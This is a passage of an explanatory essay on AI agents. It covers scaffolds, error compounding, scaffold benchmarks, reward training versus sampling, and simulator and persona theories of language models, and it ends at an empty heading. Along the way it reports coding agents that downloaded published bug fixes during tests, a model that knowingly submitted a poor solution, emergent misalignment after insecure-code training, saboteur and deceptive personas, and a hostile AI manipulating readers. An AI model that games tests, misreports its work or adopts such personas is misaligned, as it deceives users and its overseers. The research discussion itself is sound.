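
*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model write thoughts between its actions. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or produce a result, but it stays in the history and so influences later steps. The paper used Google's base model PaLM-540B with a few worked examples and didn't change its weights. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the model completed 71% of 134 new games with the best set of examples and 57% on average over six sets. Without thoughts, the best result was 45%. An agent that had imitated 100,000 expert games for each type of task completed 37%.

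A base model can therefore act in a loop, at least in a small game with examples to follow. It was less good at recovering from mistakes. Yao and colleagues examined failures on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia and found that 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They suspected that always choosing the most probable token was part of the cause.

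Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, applied the loop to any goal a user typed in. According to *DANA* (2024), it wrote a list of tasks, split those it couldn't do into smaller ones, and ran commands to search the web, execute Python code or edit files. It often got stuck in loops, which limited it to jobs slightly too tedious for a person but simple enough that it didn't get stuck. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) adds that it couldn't tell when it was stuck or had strayed from its task. Other agents also failed to notice when they were stuck, so the testers in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) ended a run if their agent kept issuing nearly identical commands.

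*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) got much further with GPT-4 in Minecraft. Its scaffold prompts GPT-4 to propose a task that suits the agent's current inventory and past failures, and then to write a program for it. The scaffold runs the program and returns the game's messages and any errors. GPT-4, prompted separately, checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. The scaffold saves working programs in a library for later use, and requests a different task after four failed rounds. For comparison, the researchers built their own version of Auto-GPT with GPT-4 and gave it the same game messages and errors.

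| Scaffold around GPT-4 | Rounds to make wooden tools | Runs that made diamond tools | Unfamiliar tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Auto-GPT with Voyager's library | not reported | not reported | 4 of 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 0 of 3 | 11 of 12 |
| Voyager | 6 | 1 of 3 | 12 of 12 |

The last column combines four tasks with three attempts at each. GPT-4 split these tasks into sub-goals for both scaffolds, so Voyager's way of proposing tasks can't explain the difference between 11 and 0. The remaining explanation, among the features Wang and colleagues say Auto-GPT lacked, is the check on whether a task had succeeded. The evidence is thin because there were few attempts and Voyager's developers built the Auto-GPT version used for comparison. Voyager also had an easier job than Dreamer 4, because its programs could call ready-made functions,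 such as one that crafts a named item, while Dreamer 4 played from the screen with a mouse and keyboard.

### How errors accumulate

Noticing failure matters because even rare errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step is right with probability 0.99 regardless of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If each step is right with probability 0.999, it succeeds with probability 0.90. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

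Now suppose the agent notices a wrong step with probability *c*, undoes it and tries again, and never rejects a right step. Each attempt is right with probability *p* and is wrong but goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Otherwise the agent starts the step afresh. The step therefore ends up right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

| Step right first time (*p*) | Errors noticed (*c*) | Success over 100 steps |
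|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | none | 0.00003 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 99% | 0.89 |

An agent that gets one step in ten wrong but catches 99% of its errors does far better than one that gets one in a hundred wrong and catches none. Retrying the steps it catches adds only about 11 attempts per 100 steps. This is why running tests helps programming agents so much, and why forecasting an agent's limits by compounding its error rate over many steps is a mistake.

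The formula assumes that the agent can undo an error and that each new attempt is independent of earlier ones, but neither is guaranteed. Auto-GPT's repeated commands were retries that changed nothing. Sinha and colleagues found with running totals that earlier errors in the history can make new ones more likely. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, gives two examples from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In one run, the model followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times, and in several runs it used most of the queries, which it couldn't recover, on a script that didn't print the answers.

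Persistence alone doesn't make a run succeed either. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. Harder tasks probably account for some of the difference, but most of the failed agents had not given up early.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Companies have put a great deal of work into scaffolds since 2023. To find out how much this work helps, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source programs. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is close to the six-line loop. Its only tool runs commands, and it never shortens the history. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, add tools for searching and editing files, much longer instructions,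 and automatic summaries of long histories. Liu and Han cut off internet access after finding that the agent had downloaded the published fix in 71% of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks three of the models solved. Each number is one run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
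| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Unlike most earlier comparisons, this one included repeated runs. Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

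The choice of scaffold did affect results for some models. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Unlike Claude Code, OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, and 34 of its trials ended at that limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

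Other comparisons gave similar results. With three open-weight models in three scaffolds, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. The model's share would presumably be larger if the models differed more in ability. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop for Opus 4.5, or between OpenAI's Codex and Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, which generates several candidate actions at every step and carries out the highest-rated one. METR warns that its versions of the commercial products were imperfect, and that people mostly use those products interactively.

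The choice of scaffold affects cost more than success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report that scaffolds differed by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task, but by only 0 to 8 percentage points in success rate. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model, but less than 10% more for another.

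### Evidence that scaffolds matter more

Several analyses reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the same source, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after allowing for cost and the choice of test. In some cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

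Most of these comparisons set one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model must write Python code for every action, against scaffolds that developers designed for a particular test. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on that baseline and that the specialised scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their tests. Connecting a scaffold poorly to a test can also greatly lower its score. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

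The two sets of results are consistent if a bad scaffold can easily make a capable model perform badly, but a good one can add only a little to a simple loop that works. METR (2024) also found that Auto-GPT and a popular implementation of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic loop when all three used GPT-4, so some of Auto-GPT's problems came from its code.

Good scaffolds seem to have helped more when models were weaker. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that LATS, the tree search that acts in a real environment, improved performance on a set of programming problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, but cost about 80 times as much to run. In the published coding scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o ranges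 from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%.

How a scaffold handles memory still matters when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of a scaffold for a model limited to a window of 20,480 tokens. The first supplied the full conversation. The second shortened old results as the window filled and responded when the model repeated work or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

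### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent gap between scaffolds also concerns memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

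| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better scores were also cheaper. The best run cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness and $19,000 in the other.

Astra was already an agent in both columns, although a few lines of code for managing memory took its results from mediocre to nearly perfect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. It scored 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and its history summarised. OpenAI explains that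 it trains its models to work with these features. The gap therefore measures how much a trained agent loses without the kind of memory it learned to use, and it doesn't show how well a base model, which never had that training, would do in either setup.

ARC Prize's comparison changes both features at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is still 61.5 points when the reasoning effort is set to "none".

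The model also had a large effect on the same test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different scaffolds. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so changing the model added 55 points. Changing the scaffold raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%.

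Testing whether a thin layer is enough requires putting a base model in the loop. METR did this with GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as setting up web servers, solving programming puzzles and answering questions using a browser. In the same basic loop, the base model succeeded 5% of the time, even with a demonstration in its prompt, and the version OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and a trained evaluator that picked the best of eight candidate actions at each step. This raised the further-trained model's success rate to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR had worked on prompts for the base model for only a day or two, and thinks more effort would probably have narrowed the gap between the two models.

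## How much training turns a base model into an agent

In METR's test, OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30% in the same loop. Anyone who calls agency a thin layer has to account for that training, and "thin" could mean at least four things. The conversion might need few lines of code, change few of the model's parameters, use little computing power, or add no abilities that the base model lacked. It can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a short program can call a model that took months to train, and a change to a few parameters can take a long search to find.

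Six lines of code are enough for a working loop, even around a base model, but the 5% figure shows that such a loop is not yet a useful agent.

### Sampling more carefully from an unchanged model

One way to find out what training adds is to see how well a model can do without it. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled answers from a model. Their method, power sampling, draws a whole answer *x* with probability proportional to *p*(*x*)^α, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives *x* and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

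This is easily confused with lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each *next token* to a power. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model plans with probability 0.4, after which it is right 95% of the time, and guesses with probability 0.6, after which it is right 55% of the time. The table shows the calculation for both methods with α = 4.

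| Answer | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, wrong | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, right | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, wrong | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Right in total | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Low temperature sharpens the first choice regardless of what follows, so the model guesses 83.5% of the time. Power sampling instead sharpens the probabilities of complete answers. Guessing splits its probability between two answers, while planning puts nearly all of its probability on one, the most likely of the four. Ji and colleagues prove that a token's weight under power sampling is always its low-temperature weight times the sum of *p*^α over all continuations that can follow it. Here that sum is 0.81 for planning and 0.13 for guessing.

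So power sampling looks ahead in a sense, but only by favouring text that stays probable, with no criterion of success. Its output distribution is the optimum of penalised reward training when the reward is the model's own log-probability and β = 1/(α − 1). If guessing produced the wrong answer 90% of the time, the most likely answer would be a wrong guess, and power sampling would lower the model's accuracy from 44% to 20%.

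Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the general condition. If *P* is the chance of a right answer at a given α, and δ is the average log-probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones, then

d*P*/dα = *P*(1 − *P*)δ.

Slightly increasing the sharpening exponent α helps exactly when right answers are more probable on average than wrong ones, with both averages taken under the already sharpened distribution. On 20 competition problems, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with the usual α = 4 than with the best exponent for each problem. The proposed method adjusts α by checking whether the sampled answers that agree with each other are also the more probable ones.

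Nobody can draw from the sharpened distribution directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du use a standard workaround, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Write the next block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and write a new version from there on.
3. Keep the new version or go back to the old one, by a rule that depends on their probabilities.
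4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times, then start the next block.

If the new versions come from the unmodified model, the program accepts each one with probability min(1, (*p*(new)/*p*(old))^(α − 1)). With α = 4, it always accepts a more probable version, and it accepts a version half as probable as the old one an eighth of the time. Karan and Du draw the new versions at low temperature, which requires a correction to this formula. On their mathematics test, the procedure generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

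The competing method in the experiments is GRPO, a common form of reward training that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Here, the rewards came only from mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate science |
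|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Most common of 16 answers | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

In mathematics, power sampling achieved 86% of GRPO's improvement over the base model. But lowering the temperature alone achieved 54%, so much of the apparent benefit of reward training comes from comparing it with a base model sampled at a higher temperature. Taking the most common of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, scored slightly higher than GRPO (78.9% against 78.5%).

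Karan and Du's wins over GRPO in programming are less impressive than they look. Their largest lead, 59.8 points, is for a small Microsoft model that GRPO training had evidently damaged, since it solved 21.3% of the programming problems before the training and 13.4% after.

Later versions mostly save time. Ji and colleagues drop the repeated rewriting. They take the eight most likely next tokens and write eight trial continuations of each to estimate the factor for what can follow. On the mathematics test, this cut the time per question for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep the rewriting but start it where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. A random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, and rewriting from there changes a few words without reconsidering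 the approach. They report higher scores than earlier samplers and reward-trained models. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, skip the blocks where the model is confident throughout. Their sampler ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and had the best or joint best accuracy in five of nine comparisons.

For single questions of this kind, a builder can get most of the benefit of reward training without changing any parameters. It is less clear what this implies for agents, whose actions often can't be undone. Ji and colleagues leave agents to future work.

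### Thirteen parameters

Developers often freeze a model's original weights and train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. An ordinary adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has between 2.5 million and 81 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents an adapter that can be as small as one parameter.

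They split each weight matrix *W* into its strongest components, *U*, Σ and *V*, by a standard decomposition, and replace it with

*W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ.

The matrices *P* are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*, and every layer can use the same few numbers. Adjusting them changes the mix of things the matrices already compute.

The headline result is that 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised a Qwen model's score on school word problems from 76% to 91%. The starting point is doubtful, however. A table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation, which would leave a gain of only a few points. Averages over six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder, are better evidence:

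| Parameters trained with GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| About 100,000 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the first model two-thirds of the improvement from full training, but its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. For the base model in the last column, training 196 parameters gave only 29% of the improvement, and 392 gave 70%. Even 392 parameters is a tiny change, though perhaps a less surprising one than 13.

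Reward training did much better than imitation at this size. With thirteen trained parameters, the first model scored 83% on the school problems when it imitated written solutions and 91% when it learned from rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains a lot of detail unrelated to whether it is right, and that a model trained to imitate has to store all of it. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, which is whether the model succeeded.

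Instructions for doing algebra wouldn't fit in 26 bytes, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the frozen weights. This is strong evidence that the change can require very few trained parameters, at least for school and competition mathematics. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores. However, Qwen models responded better than Llama models at every size, possibly because Qwen's original training data included similar problems.

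Even a small change can be hard to find. On the school problems, the search went through 7,500 questions three times, with four attempts at each question every time, so a program had to generate and mark 90,000 answers.

### The cost of training

Reward training used to take little compute compared with training the base model. By DeepSeek's figures, turning its base model V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million that went into V3. Smaller projects can use far less. *Tina* (2025) combined small adapters with reward training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep the cost down, although the model had already learned to reason by training on R1's answers.

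That share has grown. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the model's reward training was on the scale of pretraining. Companies would hardly pay for this much training if the first few per cent had given them everything they wanted. So turning a good base model into some kind of agent may take little training, while the best agents take a great deal more. The low figure for R1 reflects what one company did at one time and can't serve as a general estimate of the training required.

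### Whether reward training adds abilities

A model that answers more questions correctly may have learned something new, or it may just be giving its best answers more often. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

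| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. For programming and pictures, "base model" here means the model from which reward training started. On one mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate per attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

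Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the school problems it found hardest, and for 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer contained a valid argument. Programs that pass a full set of tests are also hard to produce by luck. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked answers, known as distillation, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

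In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences of a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a sub-goal. For each type, they found a vector that induces that kind of sentence when added to the base model's activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the trained model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the trained model's internal state determines which vector to add.

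For four models trained by reward, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, although it steered only 5–12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, it closed 11%. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that distillation teaches new methods and reward training mostly doesn't.

But the hybrid still needs a fully trained model to determine when to use each type of reasoning step. When the type of step was chosen at random, the hybrid closed only 20–28% of the gap in the two cases tested. If reward training mainly teaches a model when to check its work or start over, that may be most of what an agent needs. The method also worked less well for the larger reward-trained models, where there was more to explain. On the two harder test sets, it closed more than 80% of the gap for the two smaller models but only 49–60% for the two larger ones.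 Venhoff and colleagues warn that their types of reasoning are biased towards mathematics.

Other studies find that reward training does add abilities. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a small distilled reasoning model, not a base model, for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt, and the gains were largest where the original was weakest. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. Reward training on pairs of operations then enabled it to carry out longer chains that it had never practised, while imitation of correct answers to the same problems did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training with a curriculum can take models beyond the abilities of their base. AlphaZero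 began with random moves and gained its ability to play Go through reward training.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles do. Yue and colleagues studied training runs that existed in early 2025, on problems that a base model can often solve within a few hundred attempts, so a new ability had little room to show. They say that longer training or interaction with an environment over many turns might produce new abilities. There is also no sharp line between what a base model can and can't do, since, as they point out, even a program that picks tokens uniformly at random would eventually write a correct proof. Saying that the base model "could already do it" therefore means only that it would succeed within a number of attempts the speaker considers reasonable.

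The number of attempts a base model needs to match a trained one grows exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time, and reward training raises this to 99%. On a task with one step, the base model matches the trained model's success rate if it gets seven attempts. On a task with 50 steps and no way to correct mistakes, the trained model succeeds 61% of the time, while the base model needs about a quadrillion attempts per success. Training only made existing actions more likely at each step, but this gave the model the ability to complete the whole task. If a reliable check followed every step, the base model could retry each one until it succeeded and would need only about 100 tries in total, but few real tasks come with such a check.

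Nearly all the evidence for the sharpening view comes from short problems whose answers a program can check. This evidence supports the claim that reward training adds few new *methods* to a good base model. I would not extend that claim to jobs that take hundreds of tool calls, which the studies in this section have hardly tested.

### Ability and its use

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tries to measure how fully a model applies its capabilities to a goal, separately from the capabilities themselves. The researchers gave models tasks with blocks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. They measured each model's capabilities on simpler subtasks, then worked out how well it would do on the full task if it used those capabilities fully.

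Suppose a model is skilled enough to build the right tower 90% of the time, and random choices would build it 10% of the time. If the model succeeds 50% of the time, it is using about half of its ability for the goal. A model that is skilled enough to succeed only 50% of the time, and does, is less capable but more goal-directed.

Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic performed worse than their skills allowed. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged the model to try harder made only a moderate difference. So goal-directedness in this sense seems to be a real property of a model, distinct from its ability, and developers' training had not maximized it.

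All of these models had gone through further training, so their scores don't show how a base model would do. Taking the same measurement before and after reward training would show how much of a rise like the one METR measured came from new skill and how much from applying existing skill to the task. Letting a model attempt a mathematics problem many times can't show this, because the evaluator keeps any correct answer, so the model doesn't have to pursue the goal itself.

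## Agents that a predictor simulates

A base model is not trained to pursue a goal, but the people whose text it predicts had goals that affected what they wrote. An advertisement that begins by praising a used car is unlikely to list the car's faults later. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model therefore infers something about the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that these inferences shape the text it generates.

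Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes but does not identify the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles to predict the next item. The articles it generated contradicted one another, but 64% of them were consistent with the beliefs of one of the two coherent kinds of author, about the same share as in the training data.

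A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. No method could do better if each proposition is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything picks all five propositions from the same set with probability 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16, and in that case the text so far is indistinguishable from a coherent author's. A third of the authors believe everything, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or 98%. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one coherent kind of author, its output matched that kind 89% of the time.

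Andreas cites a similar result from real text. In 2017, researchers trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing its value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Neither this network nor the toy one has a coherent opinion, since each can generate text for either side. Andreas adds that real models infer writers' states much less cleanly than the toy network did.

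### Whose goal is it?

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling a model of this kind a simulator. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that the model predicts how a text will unfold, much as a physics simulation predicts how events will. It also retells janus's story of a user who got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model continued the first prompt as a typical text about the question, and the second as a text in which a clever AI answers it.

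Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot built on a base model as improvising a role. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. The chatbot keeps its answers consistent with each other without ever picking an object, so it may name a different one if the user regenerates the final reveal. In the same way, the model begins with many possible characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

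A predictor can simulate a character whose goal it may not share. For example, a prompt might contain a swindler's letter to a widow that breaks off just before he asks for money. A good predictor will continue the letter with a plausible emergency and a bank account number. The swindler clearly has a goal, and changing the prompt would show whether the predictor has the same goal.

| Change to the prompt | Predictor of letters | System that is after Margaret's money |
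|---|---|---|
| The next page is a warning from her niece | writes a convincing warning | writes a weak warning |
| The swindler is clumsy | writes a clumsy letter | writes the best letter it can |
| An earlier page, which the swindler hasn't seen, mentions cash in her piano | leaves out the cash | asks for the cash |

We can still predict much of what the swindler does from his own goal. If he learns that Margaret has no savings but owns jewellery, he will ask for the jewellery, so the character adapts as an agent would. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. One person can easily catch the dealer by playing both buyers and comparing the answers.

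Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no agenda of its own, but they limit this claim to base models and say that further training may blur the distinction. They also warn that the conclusion shouldn't be very reassuring. If a program posts the letter, Margaret loses her money whether or not the simulator behind the swindler wanted her to.

### Training as evidence about a character

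Companies want their models to play one character, a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that further training mostly refines the model's picture of this character, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about the sort of person who would respond that way.

Suppose the Assistant is a conscientious helper with probability 0.99 and a saboteur with probability 0.01. When a user asks for a program, the helper leaves a security hole in it once in 1,000 times, and the saboteur does so half the time. One example of an insecure program raises the saboteur's probability from 1% to

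0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 83%.

If the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have written one, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

Experiments have followed this pattern. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models trained to write insecure code also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect didn't occur when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Other researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that strengthens or suppresses the misbehaviour and also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. In a 2026 experiment, adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

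The characters seem to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations corresponding to character traits appear early in pretraining and still steer the model after later training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies one such direction for the default assistant and finds that some ordinary conversations can make a model drift away from that character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) concludes that if training assembles the assistant from fragments of many people's characters, the assistant may inherit values that nobody intended.

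Selection among characters is probably only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful examples also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. The choice of character can also mislead people even when the character tells the truth. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be true, but it would give users a false impression of what the system knows.

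### Asking for something too good

The user in janus's story asked for an AI author openly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a request for excellent work can have the same effect without mentioning AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Asking for an unusually good output conditions the predictor on an unlikely event.
2. The predictor then continues the text according to the likeliest explanation of that event.
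3. If the output is beyond human ability, the likeliest explanation may be that a powerful AI wrote it.
4. That AI may be hostile, and may have written the output to manipulate its readers.

The paper illustrates the third premise with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer.

Now suppose a user asks for the solution to a hard research problem. Before considering the quality of the work, the predictor gives a human author probability 0.999 and a powerful AI author 0.001. A human would succeed once in a million attempts, and the AI once in ten. Bayes' rule gives

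P(AI author | success) = 0.001 × 0.1 / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.000001) = 0.0001 / 0.000101 = 99%.

The answer depends heavily on how hard the problem is for people. The table keeps the AI's chance at 0.1.

| Human chance of success | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

If one in ten AI authors is hostile and all are equally capable, the probability that the output has a hostile author is 9.9%. But the paper points out that a hostile superintelligence could arrange for the world to match whatever people were going to ask for. If it succeeds every time as a result, the probability rises to 52%. The general bound on harm from conditioning is weak here because success is hardly more common than a hostile author.

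The predictor can reach this conclusion without being superintelligent or having seen examples of superintelligent writing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares it to a human researcher doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Following that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the imitation would be imperfect.

### How well the premises hold up

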